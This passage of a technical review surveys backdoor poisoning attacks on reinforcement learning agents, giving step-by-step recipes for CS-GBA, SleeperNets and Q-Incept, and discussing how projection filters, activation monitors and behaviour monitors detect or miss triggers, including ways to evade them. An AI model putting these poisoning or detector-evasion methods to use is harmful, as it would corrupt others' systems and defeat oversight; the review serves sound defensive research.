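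Another weakness is that the experimenters usually compute the attack against a different model from the one they defend. Liu and colleagues use an IQL agent trained on clean data, then apply the same corruption to Decision Transformer and the other methods. He and colleagues use an EDAC agent and take only two gradient steps per record. Neither group adapts its attack to the defence. Both also choose which records to alter at random and lower the predicted return of each one separately, instead of searching for the combination that would most harm the trained policy.

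Theory gives another reason to think that these attacks are far from the worst case. At 30% corruption, the linear lower bound for offline data rules out robustness once there are about four or more features. Robot tasks need far more than that, so a good score at 30% corruption is better evidence that the attack was weak than that the method would withstand a determined opponent.

### Backdoors in offline datasets

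The attacks discussed so far all try to lower the agent's ordinary return. BAFFLE, an attack from 2024, instead planted a backdoor by altering 10% of the records, chosen at random. It wrote a trigger into the states, using the median values of some features, and paired it with harmful actions.

Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *CS-GBA*, need only 5%. Their attacker can read and edit the dataset but does not interfere with training. It works in five steps:

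1. Train a network on the clean dataset to estimate returns.
2. Select the 5% of records where the network's estimate differs most from the reward plus the estimated value of the next state. These records have the most influence on what an agent learns.
3. In each selected record, take one feature that normally varies together with others and set it to its 95th percentile, leaving the others unchanged. This is the trigger. Each value is ordinary by itself, but the combination is rare, as if a robot's body were moving fast while its legs were nearly still.
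4. Shift the recorded action slightly in the direction that lowers the estimated return. The new action is bad but still close to actions in the data.
5. Assign the record a high reward, so that the agent learns to prefer this action when it sees the trigger.

The attack has to overcome the bias in offline algorithms against actions that are missing from the data. CQL lowers its value estimates for such actions, BCQ chooses only among actions similar to recorded ones, and IQL imitates recorded actions. The small shift in step 4 keeps the harmful action within the range that these algorithms allow.

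The table gives returns on Walker2d without the trigger and with the trigger in every tenth observation. Zhao and colleagues ran both attacks themselves.

| Algorithm | BAFFLE (10%), no trigger | BAFFLE, trigger | CS-GBA (5%), no trigger | CS-GBA, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 3,402 | 1,336 | 3,430 | 452 |
| IQL | 1,227 | 511 | 1,429 | 141 |
| BCQ | 2,052 | 1,081 | 2,035 | 372 |

Which records the attacker corrupts matters a great deal. When Zhao and colleagues selected the 5% at random, CQL still earned 2,972 with the trigger present, compared with 452 when they targeted specific records. The gradient-based attacks on Robust IQL and its successors don't target records in this way.

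Poisoning more of the dataset can make a backdoor easier to notice. With 10% of the records altered, CS-GBA reduced CQL's return under the trigger to 213, but CQL's clean return also fell from 3,430 to 2,382, which somebody testing the agent might notice. With the 5% attack on Hopper, CQL kept a clean return of 1,941, close to the roughly 2,000 of an agent trained on unpoisoned data, but earned only 33 when the trigger appeared in every tenth observation. The usual D4RL test measures only the clean return, so this agent would appear almost undamaged.

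The attack does less damage when the trigger is rarer. CQL on Walker2d still earns 3,166 if the trigger appears only in every twentieth observation. Half-Cheetah is also more stable than Walker2d. With the trigger in every tenth observation, its return under CQL fell from 4,726 to 2,873. Zhao and colleagues report returns but no attack success rates, so their figures do not show how often the agent took the planted action, or how an agent trained on clean data copes with the same false observations. On Walker2d, the comparison with randomly selected records suggests that the trigger alone does little harm. On Half-Cheetah, random selection already reduced the return to 3,310, so some of the loss may come from the false observation itself.

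Zhao and colleagues relied on the cautious algorithms alone for defence, and tried neither Robust IQL nor a defence designed for backdoors. The Huber loss may not help much, because the planted rewards are within the normal range and consistent with each other. Uncertainty weighting has a similar difficulty because almost every record that contains the trigger is false, so there are few genuine ones to outweigh them. ADG might do better, since it compares each record with its neighbours and the trigger makes one feature jump for a single step. But Liu and colleagues tested it on noise and missing values, and an attacker who knew about it could spread the trigger over several consecutive steps.

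## Can a policy meet the guarantee and still contain a backdoor?

A policy can earn the best possible return in the uncorrupted environment, giving it a suboptimality gap of zero, and still take an attacker's chosen action whenever a trigger appears. Zhang and colleagues define the learner's goal as maximizing expected return from the clean environment's ordinary starting states, and regret bounds add up similar averages. These averages give no weight to observations that never occur in clean episodes, so a backdoor triggered only by such observations does not affect them.

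Even a strong bound permits rare failures. If the gap is at most 1% of the best return, the policy may still earn nothing in one clean episode out of a hundred. A trigger that almost never occurs naturally adds almost nothing to the gap, whatever the agent does when an attacker presents the trigger.

### A sticker in the corridor

Suppose the corridor robot estimates returns with its ten square-and-action features. Its camera can recognise a yellow sticker, so the engineer adds an eleventh feature, which is 1 when the sticker is visible and the robot steps left, and 0 otherwise. Nobody has put a sticker in the corridor, so the eleventh feature is 0 in all 10,000 clean records, even though half of them are of left steps. Its weight therefore has no effect on how well the model fits those records.

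An attacker now adds ten records of left steps with the sticker in view, each with a false reward that raises the return by 0.5. Linear regression can fit all 10,010 records perfectly by keeping the ten original weights at the true returns and setting the eleventh to 0.5. If the returns were noisy, the eleventh weight would be roughly the average excess in the ten poisoned records, and a million more clean records would hardly change it.

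Without the sticker, the robot's estimates are exact and it goes right from every square. The sticker raises its estimate of a left step by 0.5. A left step is actually worth at most 0.19 less than a right step, and that largest gap is in square 4, where right is worth 1 and left is worth 0.81. So with the sticker in view, the robot goes left from every square, and if the sticker stays in view it never docks. Its clean return is 0.729, the best possible, and the attack success rate is 100%.

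The assumptions of the linear theorems can all hold in this example. If the sticker is visible for only one step at a time during training, it does not affect the true returns, so the linear value function assumption holds with a true weight of 0 on the new feature. Zhang and colleagues' adversary can show the robot a sticker and falsify the reward that follows. The attacker corrupts only 0.1% of the records, and a reward of 0.5 is within the normal range. The SEVER filter would remove nothing, because the fitted model predicts the poisoned records perfectly.

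This example does not involve a neural network. Even if theorists extended their bounds to networks, with small constants and realistic budgets, a network could satisfy the bounds and still contain a backdoor.

### How much room a backdoor needs

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, prove a general version of this for binary classifiers. They assume that clean inputs vary in fewer directions than they have features. The attacker takes some of these inputs, adds a fixed vector (the trigger) in an unused direction, and gives them the wrong label. Given enough clean data, any linear classifier with the fewest training errors will then classify clean inputs well and give nearly all triggered inputs the label the attacker wants.

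The number of poisoned samples the attacker needs is of order d divided by the failure rate it will accept. For 100 features and a 90% success rate, this is about 1,000 samples, ignoring constants and a small extra term, whether there are 100,000 clean samples or 100 million. Limiting contamination to a fixed fraction ε therefore protects less as the dataset grows, because the limit allows more poisoned samples while the number the attacker needs stays the same. The attacker may not need to know which directions are unused. If d is large enough compared with s, a random direction works with high probability, because almost all of a random vector lies outside the directions that the clean data occupy.

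Manoj and Blum call the underlying property memorization capacity, the number of separate groups of irrelevant inputs to which a model can assign any labels while still classifying clean data correctly. A backdoor of this kind is possible exactly when the capacity, counted over the triggers available to the attacker, is at least one. A capacity of k allows k backdoors at once. For the linear classifiers above, the capacity is at least d − s. It is zero for some linear classifiers whose clean data fill the whole input space, because any change to such a classifier would mislabel some clean inputs. Camera images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images, so a large network trained on them is likely to have a high memorization capacity.

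### From fixed rewards to SleeperNets

In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) planted the first backdoors in deep agents by tampering with their training. They used six Atari games, with a 3 × 3 pixel patch in the corner of the screen as the trigger. In the weaker version, the attacker changes only observations and rewards. It inserts the patch at regular intervals and sets the reward to +1 if the agent then takes the target action and −1 otherwise. Zhang and colleagues' adversary can do all of this. In the stronger version, the attacker also overrides the agent's actions so that half of the triggered steps contain the target action.

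Poisoning 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%, was enough to make the agents take the target action 99% to 100% of the time when the patch was present. In Breakout, where the player keeps a ball in the air with a paddle, agents trained under the two versions of the attack lost a life after an average of 24 and 26 states with the patch. A normal agent shown the same patch lasted 723 states. The ball takes about 20 states to return to the paddle, so the backdoored agents usually missed it almost at once. Without the patch, the backdoored agents lasted 660 and 621 states, compared with 613 for the normal agent.

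Kiourti and colleagues also tried to find the poisoned samples with activation clustering, a defence that groups training samples by the activity they cause in the network's last layer. The 20,000 poisoned samples were too few to form a separate group. Even when they raised the poisoned share of the sample to 10%, the method grouped the poisoned samples with clean ones unless they set it to look for three groups instead of two.

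However, *SleeperNets* (Rathbun et al.) proves that fixed rewards of any size fail in some environments. Suppose the target action earns only a bonus of c, while another action first loses c but then lets the agent collect c on every later step. With γ = 0.9, those later rewards are worth 9c, so the other action is much better however large c is. Fixed bonuses can also harm the clean policy, because the agent can earn extra reward by taking a longer route through more triggered states. In a car racing game, the weaker TrojDRL attack had a 73% success rate, but the agent kept only 27% of its normal return.

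SleeperNets, the attack that Rathbun and colleagues propose instead, adapts each false reward to what the agent expects to earn later. After each episode, the attacker adds the trigger to a small random share of the stored observations and edits two rewards for each:

- The reward at the triggered step becomes 1 for the target action or 0 for any other, minus the discounted value of the next state. The agent adds this value back when it computes the return, so the target action is worth 1 and every other action 0.
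- The reward one step earlier receives a correction that replaces the value of the triggered state with the value of the same state without the trigger. The agent then has no reason to seek out or avoid the trigger.

In the corridor, suppose the sticker appears in square 1 and the target action is left. A right step leads to square 2, whose value is 0.81, so the attacker reports a reward of −0.9 × 0.81 = −0.729. A left step leaves the robot in square 1, whose value is 0.729, so the attacker reports 1 − 0.9 × 0.729 = 0.344. After the robot adds the discounted values back, right is worth 0 and left is worth 1.

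### A backdoor with no effect on the clean value

For an idealised version of this attack, Rathbun and colleagues prove that poisoning does not change the value of any policy in any clean state (their Lemma 2). After the corrections cancel, poisoning can change a clean state's value only by changing the values of the clean states that follow, and those changes are discounted by γ. The largest change across clean states is therefore at most γ times itself, and since γ is below 1, it must be zero.

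By Theorem 1, a policy is optimal in the triggered states if and only if it always takes the target action there. By Theorem 2, a policy is optimal in the clean states of the poisoned environment if and only if it is optimal in the original environment. A learner that solves the poisoned task perfectly therefore learns a policy with a perfect backdoor and a suboptimality gap of zero.

The proofs assume that triggered states never occur in the clean environment and that each one corresponds to exactly one clean state. The attacker must know the value of every state under the current policy and be able to use false rewards of any size. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 at every step, for example, the attacker has to subtract 99 from a single reward. The conclusion about the finished agent also requires the learning algorithm to find an optimal policy. Better learning doesn't prevent the backdoor,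 because the backdoor is part of the solution to the attacker's task.

Deep agents are not guaranteed to be optimal, and a real attacker can only estimate the values, which SleeperNets does from the later rewards in each recorded episode. Rathbun and colleagues therefore tested the attack on PPO agents in six tasks: two Atari games, car racing, merging on a highway, steering a robot car and trading Bitcoin. With the best attack settings, the attack success rate averaged 100% over three runs in every task. The clean return averaged at least 96.5% of an unpoisoned agent's, although it varied considerably between runs. In car racing, subtracting the full value of the next state, as the theory suggests, raised the success rate from 22–23% to 97–100%.

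In the Bitcoin task, the trigger was almost the same as the sticker feature. Rathbun and colleagues added one binary input that was 1 in poisoned observations and 0 in all others.

The attacker needed to poison few steps. It stopped poisoning whenever the success rate reached 100%, which cut the poisoned share of steps from a budgeted 0.03% to 0.001% on Breakout, and from 0.005% to 0.0006% in the Bitcoin task.

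Tampering with so few steps could fall within many theorems' limits. With 1,000-step episodes, corrupting a random 0.001% of steps affects only about 1% of episodes, although the full budget of 0.03% would affect 26%. In a run of a million steps, 0.001% is ten steps, so at most ten episodes are corrupted, too few to make even the short forms of Lykouris and colleagues' bounds vacuous. The measured corruption would be higher under theorems that add up the sizes of the changes, because the false rewards can be large.

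SleeperNets also edits each episode after it ends, when the later rewards are known, whereas the adversary of Zhang and colleagues has to decide at every step. The sticker attack and the weaker version of TrojDRL don't require knowledge of later rewards.

### Do limits on rewards stop the attack?

The large false rewards make these attacks easier to detect and block. On the Atari game Q\*bert, natural rewards lie between 0 and 1, but TrojDRL and SleeperNets produced rewards as high as 6 and as low as −5. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a check for rewards outside the natural range would catch these without flagging any genuine ones. Many training programs also routinely clip rewards to a fixed range, which removes most of the false reward.

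Clipping can defeat the attack when the target action forgoes much more reward than the attacker can add. Suppose one action earns 1 on every later step, for a discounted return of 99 with γ = 0.99, while the target action ends the episode with no reward. A false reward clipped to at most 1 cannot make up the difference. The stronger version of TrojDRL also forces the agent to take the target action more often during training, but this does not help the attacker here because it leaves the action's return unchanged.

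Clipping gives no such protection where a wrong action does little harm. In the corridor, the most harmful left step loses 0.19, so a false reward of 0.5 is enough to outweigh it. A Breakout player can often stand still for several steps without harm, and SleeperNets still succeeded 100% of the time in that game with rewards limited to the natural range.

Rathbun, Oprea and Amato then designed an attack, Q-Incept, that stays within the natural range everywhere. It changes the actions in the agent's stored experience:

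1. Train a separate network on the agent's clean experience to estimate the return of each action.
2. After each episode, select a small share of the steps, with a preference for those where the agent's action was much better or much worse than average.
3. Add the trigger to the selected observations. Where the action was better than average, replace it in the record with the target action.
4. Assign the highest reward seen so far to selected steps that now contain the target action, and the lowest to the others. Adjust the preceding rewards to compensate, within the same range.

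The agent's records now show the target action leading to good outcomes that another action produced. In the example above, the target action appears to earn 1 at once and 99 later, a total of 100, which is 1 more than the honest action. Rathbun and colleagues prove counterparts of the two SleeperNets theorems for an idealised version of Q-Incept, with every reward inside the natural range. The proofs again assume that the trigger never occurs in clean data and that the attacker knows the best action in each state.

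Corruption theorems also cover this kind of tampering. In Zhang and colleagues' offline work, the adversary can replace whole records, including the actions. Their online adversary cannot edit actions, but it could wait until the agent takes the target action in a triggered state and then report the next state a better action would have led to.

The table shows attack success rates when all three attacks must keep rewards within the range seen so far. The agents use PPO, and each figure is an average over five training runs. CAGE-2 simulates defending a computer network.

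| Task | Steps poisoned | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 100% | 0% | 4.4% |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% |
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Safety Car | 0.1% | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% |
| CAGE-2 | 1% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Highway Merge | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

Limits on rewards are therefore useful against the older attacks but do very little against Q-Incept. The false actions account for most of the difference. When Rathbun and colleagues left the actions unchanged but kept the rest of Q-Incept, its success rate on CAGE-2 fell below 5%. The attack also works on an agent that learns from stored data. With deep Q-learning on Q\*bert, it succeeded 92.6% of the time, and the agent's clean return was 14,092, slightly above the 13,724 of an unpoisoned agent.

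Q-Incept has limits. On Q\*bert, its success rate fell from 98.3% with 0.03% of steps poisoned to 21.1% with 0.01%. Highway Merge was hard to attack even with 10% of steps poisoned. All rewards there are positive, so the attacker cannot penalise the agent for ignoring the trigger, and a wrong merge often ends the episode in a crash. The agent also learned this task faster than the attacker's network did. When the attacker used a network trained in advance, the success rate rose to 93.4%.

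An engineer could also look for the altered actions directly, by keeping a separate log of the actions sent to the simulator and comparing it with the stored data. This would work only if the attacker could not also edit the log. Q-Incept's extra network also slows training. In one test, training ran at 730 simulation steps per second with Q-Incept, compared with 1,038 with SleeperNets. An engineer who knew the normal speed might notice the slowdown.

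### What happens when someone shows the trigger

An attack success rate counts actions, and a single wrong action may do little harm. *UNIDOOR* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured how much return an agent loses if the trigger stays in view. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the backdoored agent kept the pole up for 495 steps without the trigger and about 10 with it. In Lunar Lander, its average score fell from 238 to −859, far below that of a random policy, because the target action kept the main engine running. A car that normally reached the top of a hill in 127 steps did not reach it in 10,000 with the trigger in view, while a random policy needed about 7,300.

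A random policy at least varies its actions, whereas these agents repeat the same wrong one. The clean suboptimality gap does not measure this loss, and even an average over real use might not reveal it. If someone triggered the backdoor in one out of 1,000 moon landings, the average score would fall by only about 1.1 points.

UNIDOOR's main contribution is a way to set the false reward without knowing the task. The attacker waits until normal training is under way, then monitors the clean return and the attack success rate. The attacker raises the false reward if the success rate lags and lowers it if the clean return drops. Over 13 combinations of task and learning algorithm, the success rate averaged 85%, and clean performance averaged 0.94 on a scale where 1 is normal. With TrojDRL's fixed rewards, the averages were 58% and 0.91.

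Like Q-Incept, UNIDOOR alters stored actions. This matters most when actions are continuous, because an agent seldom tries the exact target action. When Ma and colleagues left the actions unchanged, a combined score for clean performance and attack success fell from 0.87 to 0.45 on three simulated robots.

Without the trigger, the backdoored agents visited nearly the same states as normal ones, and their networks' activity looked the same in plots. Testers who examine only clean episodes would therefore see little evidence of a backdoor. Retraining a suspect agent is also risky. When Ma and colleagues tried a retraining method that removes backdoors from image classifiers, the agent's clean performance collapsed and did not recover.

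### Could a guarantee cover triggered observations?

Theorists could instead define the loss so that it requires the policy to do well when a trigger is present. In the corridor, an engineer who suspects yellow stickers can easily meet this requirement by copying every clean record, adding the sticker to the copy and keeping the true return. The eleventh feature then appears in 5,000 honest left steps and ten poisoned ones, so its weight drops from 0.5 to about 0.001. Right is better than left by at least 0.0729 in every square, so the sticker no longer changes the robot's choice. But the engineer has to know what the trigger looks like and that a sticker does not change which direction is best.

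Manoj and Blum prove a theorem of this kind for classifiers. It assumes that:

- the learner knows the set of possible triggers, and none of them changes an input's correct label;
- some classifier available to the learner is correct on all clean data, with or without a trigger;
- the learner can find the classifier with the lowest worst-case training error, which counts a sample as wrong if any trigger in the set makes the classifier mislabel it;
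- there are enough clean samples for low worst-case error in training to carry over to new data.

The learner then either obtains a classifier that resists every trigger in the set or discovers that its data are corrupt. Poisoned samples pair the trigger with the wrong label, but the learner also adds the trigger to copies of clean samples and keeps their correct labels. No classifier can fit both, so many poisoned samples keep the worst-case error high. Manoj and Blum found that the worst-case training error on images of handwritten digits rose with the share of poisoned samples.

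Finding the classifier with the lowest worst-case error can be computationally intractable, and engineers have only approximate methods for neural networks. Manoj and Blum also prove that when the poisoned share is moderate, learning a trigger-resistant classifier is nearly equivalent to filtering out enough of the poisoned samples, because a method for either task yields a method for the other. A guarantee over triggered inputs would be about as hard to obtain as a reliable filter, and the SEVER filter would find nothing in the sticker example.

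The set of triggers cannot include every possible change. An attacker who may alter any pixel could turn a red traffic light green, and no driver that relies on the camera could respond correctly. Rathbun and colleagues had a similar concern in the Bitcoin task, where altering a price might have made the target action the right one, so they added a new input as the trigger instead.

Reinforcement learning adds a problem with coverage. An attacker may poison only 0.001% of all steps, but if the trigger never occurs naturally, every step that contains it is poisoned. The learner then has no clean data about triggered states, as with a rare action in an offline dataset. In the theorems of Zhang and colleagues, the learner's starting states would have to include triggered ones, or the coverage factor κ could be infinite. Someone would have to produce clean experience with every trigger in the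 set. The guarantee would also have to specify how often a trigger may appear and for how long, because the damage adds up over an episode.

The engineer can also remove the spare capacity. If the engineer deletes the eleventh feature, the robot cannot respond to stickers. In a camera-based agent, no single input corresponds to the trigger, but an engineer can estimate which directions the clean observations occupy and remove all other directions from each observation before the policy receives it. This defence requires clean observations, and it works only if the trigger lies mostly in the directions it removes.

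## Does the provable defence against backdoors stop triggers it does not assume?

*Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) turns the idea of removing unused directions into an algorithm with a theorem. The algorithm is for a user who has downloaded a trained policy that may contain a backdoor and who lacks the resources to train another. Unlike the theorems about corrupted training, this one bounds the loss while an attacker is showing triggers. It also covers neural networks, because all it requires of the policy is a limit L on how fast the action probabilities change with the observation. However, it assumes that every trigger lies outside the directions that clean observations use, and the attacker chooses the trigger.

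### Projection onto a safe subspace

The defence leaves the policy unchanged and filters what it sees:

1. Run the policy for n episodes in an environment known to be free of triggers, and save one observation from each.
2. Compute the covariance matrix of these observations, which records how their components vary together.
3. Find the matrix's eigenvectors. These are perpendicular directions, and the eigenvalue of each is the variance of the clean observations along it.
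4. Keep the d directions with the largest variance. Together they form the safe subspace.
5. In use, project each observation onto this subspace by deleting its components along all other directions, then pass the result to the policy.

Suppose the corridor robot has two sensors that count the free squares to its left and right. They read (0, 4) in square 1, (1, 3) in square 2 and so on, always adding up to 4. Clean observations therefore lie on a single line, which is the safe subspace. If an attacker in square 1 adds 3 to both readings, the robot receives (3, 7), and the projection restores (0, 4). If the attacker adds 3 to the left reading only, the projection turns (3, 4) into (1.5, 2.5). It removes the part of the trigger perpendicular to the line but leaves the part along it, so the robot seems to be between squares 2 and 3.

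The theorem uses ε for the extra loss that the user will accept, not for a contamination fraction. If an observation has D components, a number of clean samples of order D/((1−γ)⁴ε²) is enough. With high probability, the filtered policy's value in the presence of triggers is then below the best clean value by at most

L/(1 − γ)² · √(λ_{d+1} + … + λ_D) + ε,

where the λs are the variances along the discarded directions. The first term is the cost of deleting details that the policy may have used. The second arises because the user has only an estimate of the safe subspace. The triggers add no term of their own, because projection onto the exact subspace would remove them completely. This holds even if the attacker chooses each trigger in the light of everything that has happened so far.

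The number of clean episodes required is again impractical. An observation in Breakout consists of four images of 84 × 84 pixels, so D is 28,224. With γ = 0.99 and a maximum possible return of 100, an ε of 10 requires about 2.8 × 10^10 clean episodes, even with all other factors set to 1. The full theorem multiplies this number by d and divides it by the square of the gap between the smallest variance kept and the largest discarded. The first term of the bound can be large too, because 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000. With L = 1, this term reaches 10 if the clean observations have a combined standard deviation of only 0.001 across all the discarded directions.

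### Two Atari games

In practice, far fewer samples were enough. Bharti and colleagues planted backdoors in agents for two games and compared their returns with and without the filter. In Boxing, the agent sees 32 bytes of game memory, one of which is always 0 in normal play. When the attacker sets this byte to 255, the agent walks up to its opponent and gets hit without fighting back. With at most 24 clean samples, the filter restored the agent's normal return.

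In Breakout, a trigger of 6 × 6 pixels near the top left of the screen made the agent stop moving and quickly lose its lives. The filter again restored the normal return, but it needed more than 20,000 samples. About 20,000 directions carried some variance, and n observations can reveal at most n directions.

The Boxing trigger is the easiest case for this defence. A byte that never changes has zero variance in any clean sample, so the filter removes the trigger however few observations it has. More samples only help it keep the information the policy needs. The user has to choose d. Bharti and colleagues did so by looking for a sharp drop in the variances, and found that the filtered agents did worse when d was too small or too large.

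### The missing tile

Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, tested the defence with an in-distribution trigger, which resembles normal observations but practically never occurs by itself. In Breakout, where the ball removes tiles from a wall, the trigger was a gap that the game's rules make practically impossible. They planted the backdoor with the stronger version of TrojDRL and ran the published defence code.

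The filter removed the white-square trigger in the corner, but not the missing-tile trigger. With the missing tile, the agent's return stayed about as low as without the defence, regardless of the number of clean samples. Changing the number of directions made little difference, apart from a slight improvement above 25,000. The defence also took several days to run, longer than training the agent.

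A simplified wall of two tiles, one behind the other, shows why the projection fails. Each observation can be written as (front, back), with 1 for a tile that is present and 0 for one that is gone. The ball has to destroy the front tile before it can reach the back one, so clean play produces only (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0). The trigger is (1, 0), where only the back tile is missing. The three clean observations do not lie on one line, so the safe subspace is the whole plane. The plane contains the trigger, so the projection leaves it unchanged.

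A subspace captures the directions in which observations vary, but not which combinations occur. The trigger here equals (1, 1) − (0, 1) + (0, 0), a combination of ordinary observations, and a projection keeps every such combination. Discarding more directions would probably not help in the real game. Tiles disappear throughout normal play, so gaps in the wall account for much of the variance, and a filter that hid the gaps would also hide where tiles remain. Keeping more directions weakens the filter further, and with all 28,224 kept, it does nothing.

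The missing tile violates the theorem's assumption, which requires that the trigger never appear in clean play and that it lie outside every combination of clean observations. An attacker has no reason to choose such a trigger. The trigger doesn't even have to be absent from clean play. Rathbun and colleagues note that SleeperNets can succeed in practice as long as triggered states are rare enough during training.

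Vyas's doctoral thesis, *Adversarial Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), accepts the assumptions that clean observations stay within bounds and that the policy responds smoothly, and rejects only the restriction on triggers. In its tests, about 21,000 samples were enough to remove the white square trigger, but no number of samples removed the missing tile trigger. Vyas also points out that researchers had rarely tested each other's defences against backdoors in deep agents.

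### Where the assumption holds by construction

The projection seems at first to do much better in *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), where Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues applied it to software that controls mobile phone networks. Operators may buy this software from outside vendors as a finished policy. Each observation contains eight measurements, such as data rates and signal strength, over 20 time steps, or 160 numbers. They kept 20 directions and planted backdoors with four attacks: TrojDRL, SleeperNets, Q-Incept and BadRL, which poisons only the most sensitive steps. The projection recovered 100% of the lost return in all four cases, even with only eight clean samples.

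But Uddin and colleagues deliberately placed the triggers outside the safe subspace. They started with a change that made the network's measurements look worse, removed the part of it inside the subspace, and used the rest as the trigger. They did this in both training and testing, so the agents learned to respond to exactly what the projection deletes.

The task was also unusually easy. The agent could either maintain the quality of service or degrade it, and maintaining it was always right. A policy that ignored its observations and always maintained it would also count as fully recovered. This may explain why eight samples were enough. Uddin and colleagues call these samples states in one place and episodes in another. If they were states, they could span at most seven directions once their average was subtracted, yet another of the paper's tests needed about ten directions for a stable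 return. The defence also achieved full recovery when triggered data made up 10% of the calibration sample, although the resulting subspace was on average about 79° away from the clean one.

A second experiment used the whole change as the trigger, including the part inside the subspace. The table compares the projection with an autoencoder trained only on clean observations. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each observation to a few numbers and then reconstructs it.

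| Attack | Share of the trigger's length outside the subspace | Return recovered by projection | Return recovered by autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

The projection works only when nearly all of the trigger lies outside the safe subspace. For SleeperNets, the component outside has two thirds of the trigger's length, but by Pythagoras's theorem the component inside still has 74%, which was usually enough to activate the backdoor. Recovery for BadRL also fell from 99.9% to zero when 10% of the calibration data contained the trigger, because the estimated safe subspace then included the trigger's direction.

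The autoencoder does better because it can learn a curved set of normal observations. In the two-tile example, it could in principle learn that the back tile never disappears first. But no theorem guarantees that it works, and here too an agent needed only to choose the same action every time to do well.

### Watching the network's activity

Vyas and colleagues propose looking for the trigger inside the policy network instead. Even if a trigger looks ordinary, the network has to react to it to switch to the planted behaviour, and this reaction may be unusual.

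The idea was tested in MiniGrid, a grid world where the agent has to reach a goal without stepping into lava. The trigger, a cross of lava squares, made the backdoored agent walk into the lava. Without the trigger, it reached the goal in about 95% of episodes, as did a normal agent. Many neurons in the backdoored agent's network responded differently to the cross than to the goal.

The detector needs only clean episodes. It records the normal range of each neuron's activity over 10,000 of them, for example from the 2nd to the 98th percentile. In use, it raises an alarm if too many neurons are outside their range. The best version caught 92% of the episodes with a trigger and wrongly flagged 3% of those without one.

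Vyas and colleagues chose this version from nine ranges and 80 alarm thresholds by its results on triggered episodes, which a real user would not have. This probably had little effect, because a user could set the threshold from clean episodes alone by accepting 3% false alarms, and most of the nine ranges separated triggered episodes from clean ones well. The false alarms are a bigger problem. If an attacker shows the trigger in one episode out of 1,000, the detector raises about 30 false alarms for each real one. Vyas and colleagues also scored whole episodes, so we cannot tell from their figures whether the alarm comes before the agent reaches the lava.

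The thesis develops the detector into an open-source tool, Neural Watchdog. The tool needs access to the network's internal activity, so it cannot protect someone who can only send observations to a policy and receive actions. It only raises an alarm, so a person or a backup system must then take over. Vyas tested it only on benchmark games and left better methods of removing triggers to future work. Neither study tested an attacker who trains the backdoor to keep each neuron within its normal range.

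### Watching what the agent does

Two defences from 2026 look for unusual behaviour. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) monitors the probabilities that the policy assigns to its actions. It computes the mean and standard deviation of each action's probability from clean episodes. At every step, it measures how many standard deviations each probability is from its mean and adds half the square of that number to a score. An action with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1 adds 18 to the score when its probability rises to 0.9.

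The defence begins to intervene when the score stays above the 95th percentile of its clean-play values for five steps in a row. From then on, it has a 50% chance at each step of replacing the agent's action with the most common action at that point in clean episodes.

Yu and colleagues also retested the projection. The table shows average returns over 1,000 episodes, without and with a trigger.

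| Game | No defence | Projection | *BehaviorGuard* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445 / 33 | 212 / 221 | 465 / 518 |
| Space Invaders | 722 / 114 | 282 / 429 | 775 / 783 |
| Seaquest | 1,663 / 141 | 902 / 825 | 1,673 / 1,656 |

The projection helped when the trigger was present, but roughly halved the return when the trigger was absent. This may not have been a fair test of the projection. In a timing comparison, Yu and colleagues computed it from ten clean episodes of at most 2,000 steps. If they did the same here, they used at most 20,000 closely related observations, too few to find all the directions that Breakout uses. The projection took 2.2 hours in that comparison, including 1,000 test episodes, far less than the several days in the 2024 study. *BehaviorGuard* took 35 minutes, and running the agent with no defence took 14.

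*BehaviorGuard* does not examine the observation, so it is unaffected by whether a trigger lies inside the safe subspace. It also worked in two-player games where the trigger is a sequence of moves by the opponent. Like the missing tile, such moves are possible observations that rarely arise by chance. In one of these games, the trigger reduced the agent's win rate from 48.7% to 18.3%, and *BehaviorGuard* raised it to 47.8%. The defence also worked against an attack that, like Q-Incept, keeps its false rewards within bounds.

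The replacement actions are a weakness because they depend on how many steps have passed, not on where the ball is, so they probably work best in games that unfold in much the same way each time. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that new conditions may require recalibration, and they leave attackers who try to evade the score to future work. An obvious way to evade it would be to plant an action that the agent often takes anyway, with its usual confidence. The score compares each probability with an average over all clean states, so it would barely register a common action taken at the wrong moment.

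Guo and Huang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, judge each action together with the observation and the steps that led to it. They use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that reports how uncertain it is about each prediction. Its uncertainty rises for inputs unlike those it has learned from. The method works as follows:

1. Record 20,000 clean episodes of up to 200 steps each.
2. Train a recurrent network and a Gaussian process to predict the final reward from the observations and actions.
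3. In use, complete the unfinished episode with the later steps of recorded ones, since the model expects whole episodes.
4. Average the model's uncertainty about the current step over these completions, leaving out the highest and lowest quarters, and raise an alarm if the result is high.

*PolicyGuard* needs no access to the policy's weights, so it also works when the backdoor is a separate program that takes over when the trigger appears. With ordinary backdoors, it rated a randomly chosen triggered step as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one about 86% of the time (chance would give 50%), whether the trigger was a pixel patch in an Atari game or an opponent's move. Guo and Huang used only the first four steps after each trigger, and their backdoored agents usually needed at least seven bad steps to fail. An alarm could therefore come early enough to prevent the failure, although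 *PolicyGuard* doesn't itself determine the response.

Against Q-Incept, it caught 75% of triggered steps in Pong and 80% in Breakout, but it also flagged about 10% of clean steps. A clean episode of 200 steps would therefore produce about 20 false alarms, so a user could not stop the agent at every alarm.

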